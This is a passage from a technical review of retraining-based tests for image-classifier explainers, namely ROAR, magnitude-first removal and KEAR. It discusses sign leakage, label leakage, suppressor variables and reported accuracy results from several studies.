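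We therefore can't tell from negative pixels on the object whether an explainer has failed, since good and poor explainers could both produce them. Cai and colleagues do not measure how many of the negative pixels in their images are weak positive contributors.

### What explaining the logit would change

In the earlier three-class example, the shape w contributes weakly to class A, adding 1 to A's logit and 3 to C's. If the scores explained the logit, then in an A image u would score +3, w would score +1 and the absent v would score 0. Removing the two highest-scoring shapes would take out u and w. The same would happen in the other classes, leaving every image empty, and the retrained accuracy would be 33% instead of 100%.

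Logit scores can still leak the class even when none of them is negative, as with the word "and" in the film reviews. If the evaluator removes only one shape, A images are left with w, B images with u and C images with v, whichever output the scores explain. Retrained accuracy is then still 100%, compared with 67% when the evaluator removes one position at random.

A feature can also have a negative logit score for a class whose probability it raises. If a feature lowers the first logit in the opening example by 0.5 and the second by 1, the probability of the first class rises from 0.665 to 0.691. The feature's logit score for that class is still negative, so highest-first removal would tend to leave it in place.

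More fundamentally, a network's predictions do not determine its logits. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the logit gradients arbitrarily without changing the predictions. In the three-class example, subtracting 2 from all three logits for each shape in the image would leave the probabilities unchanged, but w would now lower A's logit by 1. Highest-first removal of two shapes would again leave w in the A images, and retrained accuracy would return to 100%. The same explainer would thus get opposite test results on two networks whose predictions agree on every input.

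*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on an image classifier by adding a term, computed from one corner of a late network layer, to every logit. Grad-CAM, which scores image regions using such a layer, then produced strongly distorted heatmaps for logits but unchanged heatmaps for probabilities. The added term was deliberate, but Lerma and Lucas (2023) argue in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that two ordinary training runs could produce networks that differ in the same way. They generally recommend explaining probabilities, particularly with Integrated Gradients.

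Probabilities have a weakness of their own, which is that their gradients shrink towards zero when the network is nearly certain. Huaiguang Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, shows this for Grad-CAM. (He is not the Cai of "Cai and colleagues", who is Yi Cai.) If E_c is the heatmap for the logit of class c and p_c is the probability of that class, the heatmap for the probability is

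p_c × the sum, over all other classes k, of p_k·(E_c − E_k)

The heatmap faded to nothing for a photograph of an axolotl that the network recognised with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. This matters less for ROAR than for a human viewer, because ROAR uses only the ranking of pixels within an image. Shrinking all scores by the same factor doesn't change the ranking unless the computer rounds them to zero. The formula's weighting of competing classes matters more here, because the most probable competitor usually has the largest weight in the sum. Regions that support that class therefore tend to rank lowest and remain when the highest-scoring pixels are removed first.

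Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, provide some evidence that this happens in practice. They repeated experiments by Wang and Wang (2022) with a network that recognises bird species, using images for which the second most likely species had a probability above 10%. They kept only the positively or only the negatively scored regions and measured the top species' share of the top two species' combined probability. This share was 71.2% on the original images. The table gives the share with Grad-CAM scores and average colours as filler.

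| Regions kept | Scores explain the logit | Scores explain the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Positive only | 74.5% | 85.7% |
| Negative only | 42.6% | 27.7% |

The regions with negative probability scores were much stronger evidence for the runner-up than those with negative logit scores. But explaining the logit still produced negative scores. In all the Grad-CAM examples that Eriksson and colleagues show, the negative areas for the logit are larger than the positive ones.

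They did not retrain the network, so their experiment doesn't show how much either kind of score leaks in ROAR. Cai and colleagues did retrain, but they define all their explainers on the softmax output and report no runs with logits, so their accuracies cannot show how much of the leak comes from softmax. Measuring that would require running ROAR twice on the same network and changing only the output that the scores explain.

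### Two meanings of a negative score

The meaning of a score's sign also depends on the explainer. A negative Integrated Gradients score means that the feature lowered the output relative to the baseline, while a negative raw gradient means only that making the pixel brighter would lower the output.

Pixel 3 of the four-pixel classifier, which is normally dark in a 3 and lit in an 8, shows the difference.

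| Pixel 3 | Raw gradient | Integrated Gradients, black baseline | Grey baseline (0.5) | White baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lit (1) | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Dark (0) | −1.5 | 0 | +0.75 | +1.5 |

The image looks more like a 3 when pixel 3 is dark, but the raw gradient is equally negative whether the pixel is dark or lit. A negative raw gradient is therefore not in itself evidence against the class. Integrated Gradients gives the dark pixel a positive score if the baseline is brighter than black, so the explanation of sign leakage in terms of shared evidence fits Integrated Gradients better than it fits raw gradients or SmoothGrad. Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's brightness, which gives a rough contribution relative to black. For this linear classifier, the result is identical to Integrated Gradients with a black baseline.

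Raw gradients can leak in another way. In a linear classifier, the gradient for a given class is the same for every image, so the pixel ranking depends only on which class is being explained. Suppose the images have four pixels and the classifier's output for "8" is the negative of its output for "3". Removing the highest-ranked half of the pixels might then remove pixels 1 and 2 from every image explained as a 3, and pixels 3 and 4 from every image explained as an 8. The missing pixels would reveal which class the evaluator chose. Gradients in deep networks vary from image to image, which should weaken this signal, but evaluators still have reason to be careful about where the chosen class comes from.

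### True class, predicted class or no class

An evaluator can explain each image's true class or the class the network predicts. Some explainers do not need a class. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) calls an explainer class-dependent if its scores for the same input change with the class being explained. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM are class-dependent.

They show that scores computed for the true class can leak that class. In one of their illustrations, a model uses a hospital discharge summary to predict a 55% chance that the patient will be readmitted. If the explanation for readmission omits the word "denies" from "denies chest pain", it hides evidence against readmission, and the chance may appear to be 80%.

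Jethani and colleagues prove in Lemma 1 that, when the explainer uses true labels, the top-ranked features can predict the label better on average than the whole input does. Their proof uses an example in which the feature x₁ is a random number between 0 and 1, the feature x₂ is always 0.5, and the label is 1 with probability (x₁ + x₂)/2 and otherwise 0. The explainer ranks x₁ first when x₁ points to the true label and ranks x₂ first when it doesn't. If x₁ is 0.2 and the label happens to be 1, the two features together give this label a probability of 35%, while the top-ranked feature, x₂, gives it 50% alone.

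Retraining makes the leak worse, because a new model can also learn from which feature is missing. The table shows the best possible accuracy in this example, which is 62.5% with both features visible.

| Class that the scores explain | Top feature removed | Top feature kept |
|---|---|---|
| True class | 68.75% | 81.25% |
| Predicted class | 50% | 62.5% |

When the scores explain the true label, removing the top feature leaves x₁ visible only when it points to the wrong label. A retrained model can learn to predict the opposite of x₁ and be right in all of these cases, which make up 37.5% of the data. It guesses on the rest and gets half of them right, for a total accuracy of 68.75%. Removing the most important feature therefore raises accuracy above what was possible with the complete data. When the scores explain the predicted label, x₁ always ranks first because the prediction follows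 it, so x₁ is always removed and the retrained model can only guess.

By Lemma 2, this cannot happen with class-independent scores, meaning scores computed from the input alone. The altered input is then a processed version of the original, and processing cannot add information about the label. Scores for the predicted class also qualify, since the network computes its prediction from the input. Jethani and colleagues prove the lemma for average log-likelihood, the average logarithm of a model's probability for the true label. The same reasoning limits accuracy. Altering an original image and then applying the retrained network is one way to classify original images, so the retrained network can't be more accurate than the best possible classifier of those images.

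Using true labels on test data removes this limit. The STL-10 network of Cai and colleagues classifies 80.91% of clean test images correctly. If a retrained network could identify the explained class from every altered image and gave that class as its answer, its accuracy would be 100% if the scores explained the true class and 80.91% if they explained the predicted class. The choice probably matters less for the training images, where a well-fitted network's predictions mostly agree with the labels. Cai and colleagues do not specify which class they explained in their test images. Their retrained accuracies with signed rankings all stayed below the accuracy on clean images, which is compatible with either choice.

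However, using predicted labels does not prevent sign leakage. In the three-class example, the predicted labels match the true labels, so the leak is the same. Lemma 2 does not contradict this, because it limits the information in the whole input, not in a single feature.

Huaiguang Cai prefers predicted labels for a different reason. He argues that true labels mix the network's accuracy into the evaluation of the explainer. In his example, a network mistook a tiger shark for a hammerhead. The heatmap for "hammerhead" highlighted the tail, which suggests that the tail caused the mistake.

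Scores for the predicted class can still mislead about individual inputs. Jethani and colleagues prove this in Lemma 3 with an example in which x₁ is 1 in 80% of cases and x₂ is 1 in half of them. The predicted class is certain if x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and has a probability of 50% otherwise. The explainer shows only x₁ if x₁ is 1, and only x₂ if x₁ is 0. When both features are 1, the reader sees only x₁ and infers a probability of 75%. When both are 0, the reader sees only x₂ and infers 90%. The class therefore looks more likely than it is in half of all cases, although the explanation doesn't predict the class better than the full input on average.

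### Experiments with class-independent scores

Jethani and colleagues tested ten explainers on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge summaries. For each task, they trained one evaluation model on randomly masked inputs, revealed the top-ranked features step by step, and recorded the log-likelihood of the true label. This model never trains on an explainer's selections, so it cannot learn to infer the label from which features were selected, as a network retrained in ROAR can.

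When the scores explained the true class, many of the seven class-dependent explainers did better with some of the features than with all of them, on all three datasets. Leakage could cause this, but so could an imperfect evaluation model. To gauge the model's effect, Jethani and colleagues checked two explainers that cannot leak the label on average. Each did better than the full input in only one case, and only slightly, so leakage probably accounts for most of the class-dependent explainers' gain.

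Jethani and colleagues propose the two explainers, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL. Both rate a set of features by how closely the prediction from that set matches the prediction from the full input across all classes. A feature's score is its Shapley value, the average amount by which adding it to sets of other features improves the match. FastSHAP-KL trains a network to estimate these scores in a single step. They call such explainers distribution-aware and prove that the best possible explainer for their test, among those that may not use true labels, is distribution-aware.

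In practice, the advantage over scores for the predicted class was small. The table shows the best result of each type, measured as log-likelihood averaged over the share of features revealed. Values closer to zero are better.

| Data | Best distribution-aware explainer | Best explainer of the predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| Heart recordings | −0.068 (REAL-X) | −0.069 (Grad-CAM) |
| Retinal photographs | −1.400 (FastSHAP-KL) | −1.443 (Integrated Gradients) |
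| Discharge summaries | −0.618 (SHAP-KL) | −0.614 (LIME and SHAP-S) |

Only the difference for retinal photographs exceeds the statistical uncertainty. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10, where SHAP-KL scored −1.008 and SHAP-S, its class-dependent counterpart, scored −1.461.

Distribution-aware scores can still be negative. Applying the SHAP-KL formula directly to the three-class network, with removed shapes treated as absent, gives u a score of +0.53 and w a score of −0.14 in an A image. On its own, w makes the network predict C, which is far from its prediction for the full image. Removing the two highest-scoring shapes would again leave w behind. Leaving the class out of the calculation therefore keeps the true label out of the scores, but the order of removal can still reveal the class.

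Explaining a single class is the right choice for some purposes. Jethani and colleagues mention a model that predicts which molecules stop a bacterium from growing, where a chemist wants to know what raises the probability of that outcome. The evaluator then explains the same class for every input, so the choice of class cannot reveal anything about a particular input.

### A stricter definition of leakage

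*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) defines label leakage so that it also covers selections made without the label. The definition compares two probability distributions over the labels, one based only on the values of the visible features and the other also based on the method's choice to show these features and hide the rest. The method has label leakage if the two distributions ever differ. They differ in the three-class example, where w alone fits both A and C, but a w that survives highest-first removal fits only A.

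Their own example has two independent features, each 0 or 1, and the label is their sum. The method shows the first feature if both are 1, shows nothing if both are 0, and otherwise shows the second feature. A visible first feature means the label is 2, a visible second feature means it is 1, and an empty input means it is 0. A model can therefore predict the label perfectly, although the method never shows both features. The method never uses the label directly, so it is class-independent and Lemma 2 applies. The visible features predict the label no better than the full input does, but they reveal far more about it than their values alone would.

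Label leakage has a counterpart, feature leakage, in which the selection reveals the values of hidden features. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a method is free of both if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the features it shows. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) introduced REAL-X because earlier methods encoded the prediction in their choice of features. Jethani and colleagues count REAL-X as distribution-aware, but it fails the condition that Oosterhuis and colleagues give. In a test with ten yes-or-no features, Oosterhuis and colleagues calculated the best accuracy a leak-free method could reach for each number of visible features. REAL-X and three other methods exceeded it.

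The condition is very strict. Oosterhuis and colleagues propose a method that meets it by revealing features in steps, choosing each step using only the features already visible. The first step therefore cannot depend on the input. Random removal also meets the condition, as does removing the same pixels from every image. A ranking that an explainer computes separately for each image will almost always violate it, because the score of a visible pixel generally depends on the hidden pixels as well. We should therefore expect some leakage whenever ROAR uses such a ranking, even if no score is negative and no true label is involved.

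## Ranking features by magnitude before removing them

Strongly negative features survive highest-first removal because they are at the bottom of the ranking. The simplest remedy is to ignore the sign when deciding what to remove. Magnitude-first removal runs as follows:

1. Compute a signed score for every feature of every training and test input.
2. Replace each score with its absolute value.
3. Rank the features within each input, largest absolute value first.
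4. Replace the top t percent with the filler, retrain, and compare the accuracy with that after random removal.

Cai and colleagues write this version of the test as |ROAR|. In the earlier example of a 1,000-pixel image, removing the 90% of pixels with the highest signed scores left the 100 most negative pixels. Removing the 90% with the largest magnitudes instead takes out all 600 pixels with sizeable scores and 300 of the 400 with scores close to zero. According to the explainer, the remaining 100 pixels hardly affected the output.

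Each pixel in a colour photograph has a red, a green and a blue score, so the evaluator must also decide how to combine them. Suppose the scores are +2, −2 and 0. If the evaluator adds them and then takes the absolute value, the pixel scores 0 and is removed last. If the evaluator takes the absolute values before adding, the pixel scores 4 and may be among the first removed.

### Two meanings of "most relevant first"

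Many older papers call their removal order "most relevant first". *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* defines this as descending order of importance and describes ROAR as using the same order with retraining. For a signed explainer, this normally means removing the highest scores first, so a pixel with a score of −5 goes last. Cai and colleagues use the similar term "relevant-first occlusion" for removal by magnitude, where the same pixel goes early.

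Ranking by magnitude and ranking by signed score give the same order for explainers that never give negative scores, so a single experiment can contain both. Samek and colleagues combined the three colour gradients of each pixel into a norm, which is never negative, and so removed pixels by magnitude. For Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, they added up the colour scores and kept the sign, so they removed pixels by signed score. Cai and colleagues point out the same mixture in the ImageNet results of Hooker and colleagues. Raw gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop had signed rankings, while squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad were in effect ranked by magnitude.

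*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), an earlier version of the paper by Lundberg and colleagues, already ranked features by magnitude, but without retraining. It also tested positive and negative scores separately. Removing the features with the most positive scores should lower the model's output, and removing those with the most negative scores should raise it. Removal by absolute value isn't designed to push the output in either direction, so that test measures accuracy instead.

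In *AXIL*, Geertsema and Lu (2026) use a related procedure for scores of each training example's influence on a prediction. They remove the examples with the largest absolute scores, retrain, and record the absolute change in the prediction.

### The three-class example by magnitude

In the earlier three-class example, an image of class A contains the shapes u and w, which score +0.59 and −0.14, and the absent shape v scores 0. Ranking by magnitude puts u first, w second and v last.

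| Class | Order of removal | Left after one removal | Left after two removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | u, w, v | w | nothing |
| B | v, u, w | u | nothing |
| C | w, v, u | v | nothing |

After two removals, every image is empty and the retrained network can only guess, with an accuracy of 33%. Random removal leaves accuracy at 44%. The exact scores therefore beat the random order here, although the same scores looked worthless under highest-first removal, which left accuracy at 100%.

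After one removal, however, accuracy is still 100%, as with signed scores, because the top-ranked shape has a positive score in every class and both orders remove it first. Ranking by magnitude helps only once removal reaches the negative features, so a result at a single low level of removal can still mislead. The example also assumes that a removed shape looks the same as an absent one. If the filler were recognisable, the removed positions would identify the class. This is mask leakage, and switching from signed scores to magnitudes cannot prevent it.

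Ranking by magnitude has a further advantage when there are only two classes. The two probabilities add up to 1, so anything that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. The raw gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients scores for one class are therefore the negatives of the scores for the other, and their magnitudes are identical. The ranking is the same whichever class the evaluator explains, so the choice of class cannot leak the true label. This doesn't extend to three or more classes.

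### The squaring experiment

Hooker and colleagues tried magnitude ranking on photographs in 2018, before anyone had described sign leakage in these terms. They took a single map from each explainer, without noise averaging, and squared the scores, which produces the same ranking as taking absolute values.

Ranking by magnitude moved raw gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop from worse than random to slightly better than random. Guided Backprop improved most clearly, by 8.43 points (± 0.97) at 90% removal. Subtracting this from its ImageNet accuracy of 70.38% would give about 62%, just below the 63.53% for random removal. Hooker and colleagues concluded that magnitude may be far more informative than direction about a feature's importance, and that a negative signal may matter as much as a positive one.

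This is better evidence for sign leakage than a comparison between explainers, because only the order of removal changes, while the network, explainer, filler and retraining stay the same. But accuracy fell only slightly below the random line, and one would expect a much larger drop if the explainers were good and sign leakage were the only problem with the original results. Either these explainers are little better than chance at finding the important pixels, or photographs contain so much redundant information that even a good single map makes little difference.

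Squaring also does not explain why squared SmoothGrad succeeds. The table compares versions of Guided Backprop on ImageNet with 90% of pixels removed.

| Scores used for the ranking | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Single map, signed | 70.38% |
| Single map, squared | about 62% |
| Average of 15 noisy maps, signed | 64.93% |
| Average of 15 noisy maps, each squared first | 15.53% |

Squaring a single map accounts for roughly 8 of the 55 points between the first row and the last. The order of squaring and averaging may also matter, because averaging signed maps cancels slopes of opposite sign, and taking absolute values of the finished map can't recover the lost influence. The shape of the removed area probably matters as well, because squared SmoothGrad tends to remove whole objects.

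### Results on three small datasets

Cai and colleagues tested magnitude-first removal on the same three datasets, but retrained only the classification head, the last layer of the network. The table gives test accuracy in percent with 90% of pixels removed. Random guessing would score about 10%.

| Dataset | Random removal | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
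| MNIST | 32.87 | 22.07 | 23.05 | 11.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.12 | 20.04 | 20.30 | 19.65 |
| STL-10 | 15.30 | 13.20 | 14.50 | 13.16 |

On CIFAR-10, all three explainers did slightly worse than random removal, by 0.5 to 1.2 points. Random removal had already brought accuracy to within about 9 points of guessing, so a good explainer had little room to stand out, but these figures can't count as support. Cai and colleagues describe Integrated Gradients as well separated from the random line on all three datasets, but it isn't at 90% removal on CIFAR-10. On STL-10, raw gradients and Integrated Gradients beat random removal by about two points, and SmoothGrad beat it by less than one. Results there typically varied by about half a point between repetitions.

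Only MNIST shows a large effect. Its most impressive result is for Integrated Gradients, where accuracy was 11.35% in all five repetitions, exactly the share of 1s in the MNIST test set. A network that always predicts "1" would get the same accuracy, so the altered images were probably blank. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives black pixels a score of zero, and only about a fifth of the pixels in a typical digit are not black. If the filler is also black, removing the 90% of pixels with the largest magnitudes erases the whole digit. Ranking the pixels by brightness would do the same without using the network.

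These accuracies are not comparable with the earlier ones for highest-first removal, such as 97.02% for Integrated Gradients on MNIST, because those came from networks retrained in full. The difference between 97.02% and 11.35% reflects changes in both removal order and retraining, and Cai and colleagues do not separate the two effects. In one example they give with full retraining, magnitude-first removal with Integrated Gradients left accuracy 6% below random removal.

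### ImageNet and a result that signs cannot explain

The same procedure separated the explainers more clearly on ImageNet, where Cai and colleagues used ResNet-50 and SwinT, a transformer. Accuracies are again in percent, measured after retraining only the head.

| Ranking | ResNet-50, 50% removed | ResNet-50, 90% removed | SwinT, 50% removed | SwinT, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.11 | 12.98 | 45.39 | 8.01 |
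| Raw gradient | 27.70 | 9.41 | 49.23 | 13.11 |
| SmoothGrad | 18.51 | 7.60 | 24.14 | 3.06 |
| Integrated Gradients | 20.94 | 6.92 | 47.98 | 6.61 |

When pixels are ranked by magnitude, SmoothGrad is well below the random line for both networks, although it often did worst with signed rankings. Removing half the pixels in this order leaves ResNet-50 with about half the accuracy it has after random removal. This fits the idea that SmoothGrad's scores contained useful information about location all along.

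On SwinT, however, the raw gradient is worse than random at both levels, even though its ranking ignores signs. A result above the random line therefore does not prove sign leakage. The explainer may be poor for that network, or the leak may come from another source, such as the positions of the removed pixels.

Cai and colleagues suggest that cancellation inside the explainer could be one reason Integrated Gradients stays close to the random line on SwinT. Their example is the function (x₁ − x₂)², explained at (1, 1) with (0, 0) as the baseline. Both features matter, because removing either one alone changes the output from 0 to 1. But x₁ equals x₂ everywhere on the straight line from baseline to input, so the slope along it is zero and both features get a score of 0. Removing the features with the largest magnitudes first would therefore leave these two until last.

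### What the test no longer checks

An explainer that reversed the sign of every score would get exactly the same result. In an A image, it might give u a score of −0.59 and w a score of +0.14, which would present the most important evidence for A as evidence against it. Magnitude-first removal would still delete u and then w, so accuracy would still be 33%.

How much the loss of sign matters depends on what the scores are for. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) examines models that predict students' answers from their learning history. It ranks features by their mean absolute Shapley values, removes the top ones and retrains. This lowered performance more than removing random features did, for every number of features removed, on both datasets and in all three repetitions. The paper attributes most of this difference to the fact that any reasonable ranking beats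 chance. It also warns that unsigned values cannot support a statement such as "longer gaps predict failure", so it reports signed scores separately. Because the mean produces one ranking for all students, the test removes the same features from every input. This avoids the leaks that arise when rankings differ between inputs.

Ignoring the sign does less harm with raw gradients because, as Samek and colleagues observed in 2015, a negative gradient is not in itself evidence against the class. With Integrated Gradients, the sign is part of the explanation, so an evaluator needs to test it separately before endorsing it. The tests for positive and negative features in *Explainable AI for Trees* are one option, although without retraining, the altered inputs may be unlike the data the network was trained on.

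### Suppressor variables

A feature can also have a large score without containing any information about the class. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) discusses suppressor variables, which improve a model's predictions although they have no statistical association with what the model predicts. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may need a patient's age to judge whether a reading is unusually high. Age is then a suppressor. In photographs, lighting or weather could be suppressors.

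The simplest example from Haufe and colleagues defines one feature as X₁ = Y − X₂, where Y is the class and X₂ is independent of it. Suppose Y and X₂ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. On its own, X₂ has 0 bits of information about the class and X₁ has 0.5 bits, but the pair has 1 bit because adding the two features gives Y exactly. Removing X₂ and retraining therefore lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%. Haufe and colleagues argue that tests based on removal, including ROAR, thus make an explainer look faithful when it gives high scores to suppressors such as X₂.

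Ranking features by magnitude can make suppressors more prominent. In another of their examples, X₁ is the class (−1 or 1) plus noise, and X₂, the suppressor, is only noise, correlated with the noise in X₁. If the correlation c is positive, the best linear model gives X₂ a negative weight, equal to −c·s₁/s₂ times the weight of X₁, where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two noises. With c = 0.8, s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the weight of X₂ is −1.6 times that of X₁. Ranking the raw gradients for class 1 from highest to lowest therefore puts X₁ first, while ranking them by magnitude puts X₂ first.

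Whether ROAR would reward removing the suppressor first, as the magnitude ranking does, depends on the other features. The best possible accuracy is 80% with both features, 69% without the suppressor and 50% without X₁. Removing one of the two at random leaves 60% on average. Removing the suppressor lowers accuracy less than that, so ROAR correctly rates the magnitude ranking as worse than random. If the data also contain eight features of unrelated noise, removing one of the ten at random leaves 76% on average. Removing the suppressor still leaves 69%, so the same ranking now appears better than random. Photographs have many unimportant pixels, so they are probably closer to the ten-feature example.

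In the artificial data of Hooker and colleagues, by contrast, removing all twelve "useless" features didn't lower retrained accuracy. These features were suppressors too, since the model used them to subtract noise from the other four, but those four could presumably still cancel the shared noise among themselves. ROAR detects a suppressor only when the remaining features can't cancel the same noise.

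*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows mathematically that several explainers, as well as the occlusion test without retraining, give suppressors non-zero importance when features are correlated. *XAI-TRIS*, a benchmark of artificial images in which the important pixels are known, found that explainers did worse when neighbouring background pixels were correlated than when the background was independent noise, and attributes this to suppressors. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are nearly always correlated.

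A high score for a suppressor such as age isn't necessarily a mistake. It is correct if the scores are meant to show which inputs the model uses, but misleading if they are meant to show which inputs are signs of the disease. Retrained accuracy cannot determine which of these two readings a set of scores supports.

### The data-processing argument

A more general objection is that an improved ROAR result after taking absolute values need not mean that the ranking describes the model better. Song and colleagues base a critique of this kind on the data-processing inequality, a theorem stating that processing a message cannot add information about its source. They treat the explainer E as a random choice among several candidates. For an image x, it produces a map of scores A, and an evaluator then changes the map with a fixed operation k that doesn't use the model or the data. The theorem gives

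I(E; A | X = x) ≥ I(E; k(A) | X = x)

The changed map cannot contain more information about the explainer than the original. Song and colleagues conjectured that some operations would still improve the ROAR result, and tested a slight Gaussian blur and replacing each score with the largest one in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. Both generally lowered retrained accuracy on CIFAR-10, house numbers and bird photographs, most strongly on the birds. The results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive, probably because its maps are already coarse.

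Taking absolute values uses only the attribution map, permanently discards the sign of each score, and improved the results of Hooker and colleagues. Song and colleagues did not test it separately because most of their maps were already squared.

Their argument, however, doesn't carry over from the maps to the altered images. The inequality holds for the complete maps, but ROAR uses only the set of top-ranked features, and discarding the signs can make that set more informative. Suppose one explainer gives two features the scores 1 and −2, another gives them 1 and 0, and the evaluator removes the top-ranked feature. Ranking by signed score removes the first feature for both explainers, so the altered images are identical and contain no information about which explainer was used. Ranking by magnitude removes the second feature for the first explainer and the first feature for the second, so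 the altered image identifies the explainer, which is 1 bit of information if both are equally likely. The inequality therefore doesn't show that magnitude-first removal tests less of what the explainer found.

Song and colleagues removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area from bird photographs, without using a model to choose the pixels. With 30% removed, retrained accuracy was 72.69% for scattered pixels and 43.84% for the rectangle. At the highest removal level, the accuracies were 61.95% and 5.33%, respectively. A compact hole destroys much more information because the neighbours of a missing pixel are missing too. Across explainers, they also found a close linear relationship (R² between 0.83 and 0.96) between accuracy and the total variation of the maps, which measures how much neighbouring scores differ.

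Taking absolute values can produce some of the same benefit as blurring. Neighbouring scores of +3 and −3 differ by 6, but their absolute values are equal, and taking absolute values never increases the difference between two scores. A map whose signs flip from pixel to pixel may therefore produce more compact holes when ranked by magnitude. Part of the gain in the squaring experiment could come from this compactness rather than from stopping the sign leak. The same bias could explain much more of the success of squared SmoothGrad, and scattered random pixels seem too easy a comparison for that method. Song and colleagues recommend reporting such factors alongside ROAR results. For magnitude rankings, this would mean reporting the total variation of the maps before and after taking absolute values, and adding a random baseline whose holes are about as compact as the explainer's.

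## Keeping the highest-scored features instead of removing them

Ranking by magnitude gets rid of strongly negative features but ignores the sign. An evaluator who wants to use the sign can reverse the order of removal instead. This is KEAR, short for "keep and retrain":

1. Compute a signed score for every feature of every training and test input.
2. Rank the features within each input from the highest score to the lowest.
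3. Keep the top of the ranking, for example the top 10%, and replace everything below it with the filler.
4. Retrain the model on the altered training inputs and measure its accuracy on the altered test inputs.
5. Compare this with the accuracy after keeping the same share of features at random.

In this test, higher accuracy favours the explainer. The random line is the same as in ROAR, since a random order has no meaningful top or bottom. Sarpong and Commey describe the test, under its older name KAR, as the dual of ROAR and count both among the more defensible tests of an explainer.

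### A less demanding question

According to Cai and colleagues, ROAR measures whether an explainer has found all the features relevant to the task, while KEAR measures whether the features it ranks highest are influential. The two tests can disagree when features are redundant. In the earlier example of the two blood pressure readings, a correct explainer scored poorly on ROAR because removing the first reading barely lowered accuracy. The same explainer scores well on KEAR because keeping the first reading preserves accuracy.

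This leniency lets incomplete explanations score well. Suppose a network recognises a bird by its beak and its wing pattern, and either would be enough. An explainer that highlights only the beak would lose nothing in KEAR, although it has missed half of what the network uses. High accuracy also shows only that a new network can use the kept features, not that they influenced the original one.

The result can depend on how many features the evaluator keeps. Jethani and colleagues give an example with three features. The first two together determine the label but are weak predictors separately, while the third alone predicts it almost perfectly. The third is therefore the best single feature to keep, but the first two are the best pair. No ranking can be best at both sizes, because a ranking's top two features always include its top one.

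### Results with 90% of pixels removed

Cai and colleagues ran KEAR with full retraining on the same three datasets they used for ROAR. The table gives test accuracy in percent when only the top 10% of pixels remain.

| Dataset | Clean images | Random | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.04 | 78.62 | 94.38 | 97.34 | 98.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.43 | 63.34 | 72.58 | 83.45 | 83.86 |
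| STL-10 | 80.91 | 60.19 | 60.42 | 62.71 | 71.99 |

None of the three explainers does worse than random here, although all three did in ROAR. Their order also matches what Cai and colleagues expected from theory, with Integrated Gradients first on every dataset. However, Integrated Gradients leads SmoothGrad by only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, and the raw gradient leads random selection by only 0.2 points on STL-10. Both gaps are smaller than the variation between repetitions, so neither is a reliable difference.

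On MNIST, keeping the 78 of 784 pixels that Integrated Gradients scores highest gives almost the same accuracy as the whole image. Black pixels again score zero, so the kept pixels lie almost entirely on the digit and make up roughly half of it. Keeping the brightest pixels might work nearly as well without any explainer. The lead of almost 12 points over random selection on STL-10 is more convincing, because this shortcut isn't available in photographs.

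### The dispute over the keep test

Hooker and colleagues had already tried the keep test in the appendix of their ROAR paper and called it "a poor discriminator between estimators". They found that most explainers performed similarly, and concluded that identifying pixels worth keeping is easier than identifying those whose removal does the most damage.

Cai and colleagues consider this conclusion misleading. Hooker and colleagues compared signed explainers with unsigned ones such as VarGrad. In ROAR, sign leakage raises accuracy only for the signed explainers, which widens the gap between the two groups. KEAR then looks weak compared with this exaggerated gap. This can be checked against the ImageNet accuracies.

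| Ranking | Negative scores possible? | Top 10% kept | Top 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 63.60 | 63.53 |
| Sobel edge filter | no | 65.79 | 65.94 |
| Raw gradient | yes | 67.63 | 66.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | 70.38 | 68.20 |
| Guided Backprop | yes | 71.03 | 70.38 |
| Squared SmoothGrad on gradients | no | 63.25 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad on gradients | no | 53.38 | 10.41 |

The five explainers differ by up to 60 points when the evaluator removes the top pixels and up to 18 when the evaluator keeps them. The three signed explainers differ by at most 3.6 points with removal and 3.4 with keeping. So Cai and colleagues are right that most of ROAR's apparent ability to tell explainers apart comes from the gap between signed and unsigned ones.

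Their answer does not explain the last two rows, though. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad have no negative scores, so sign leakage cannot have distorted their ROAR results. They were by far the best explainers in that test, yet keeping their top pixels is no better than keeping random ones. VarGrad's 53.38% may be an error, because it is ten points below squared SmoothGrad's 63.25% and the two are much closer elsewhere in the same test. They differ by at most 1.2 points on the other two datasets of Hooker and colleagues, and by less than half a point on ImageNet when they use Integrated Gradients or Guided Backprop. But even if the VarGrad figure is wrong, squared SmoothGrad still scores below an edge filter that doesn't use the network.

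The shape of the selected area could explain this. Both explainers tend to select whole objects, and Song and colleagues found that removing one compact area destroys far more information than removing scattered pixels. By the same reasoning, keeping a compact area should preserve less information than keeping the same number of scattered pixels, because neighbouring pixels are largely redundant. Selecting whole objects would therefore put these explainers at a disadvantage in KEAR, even though it helps them in ROAR.

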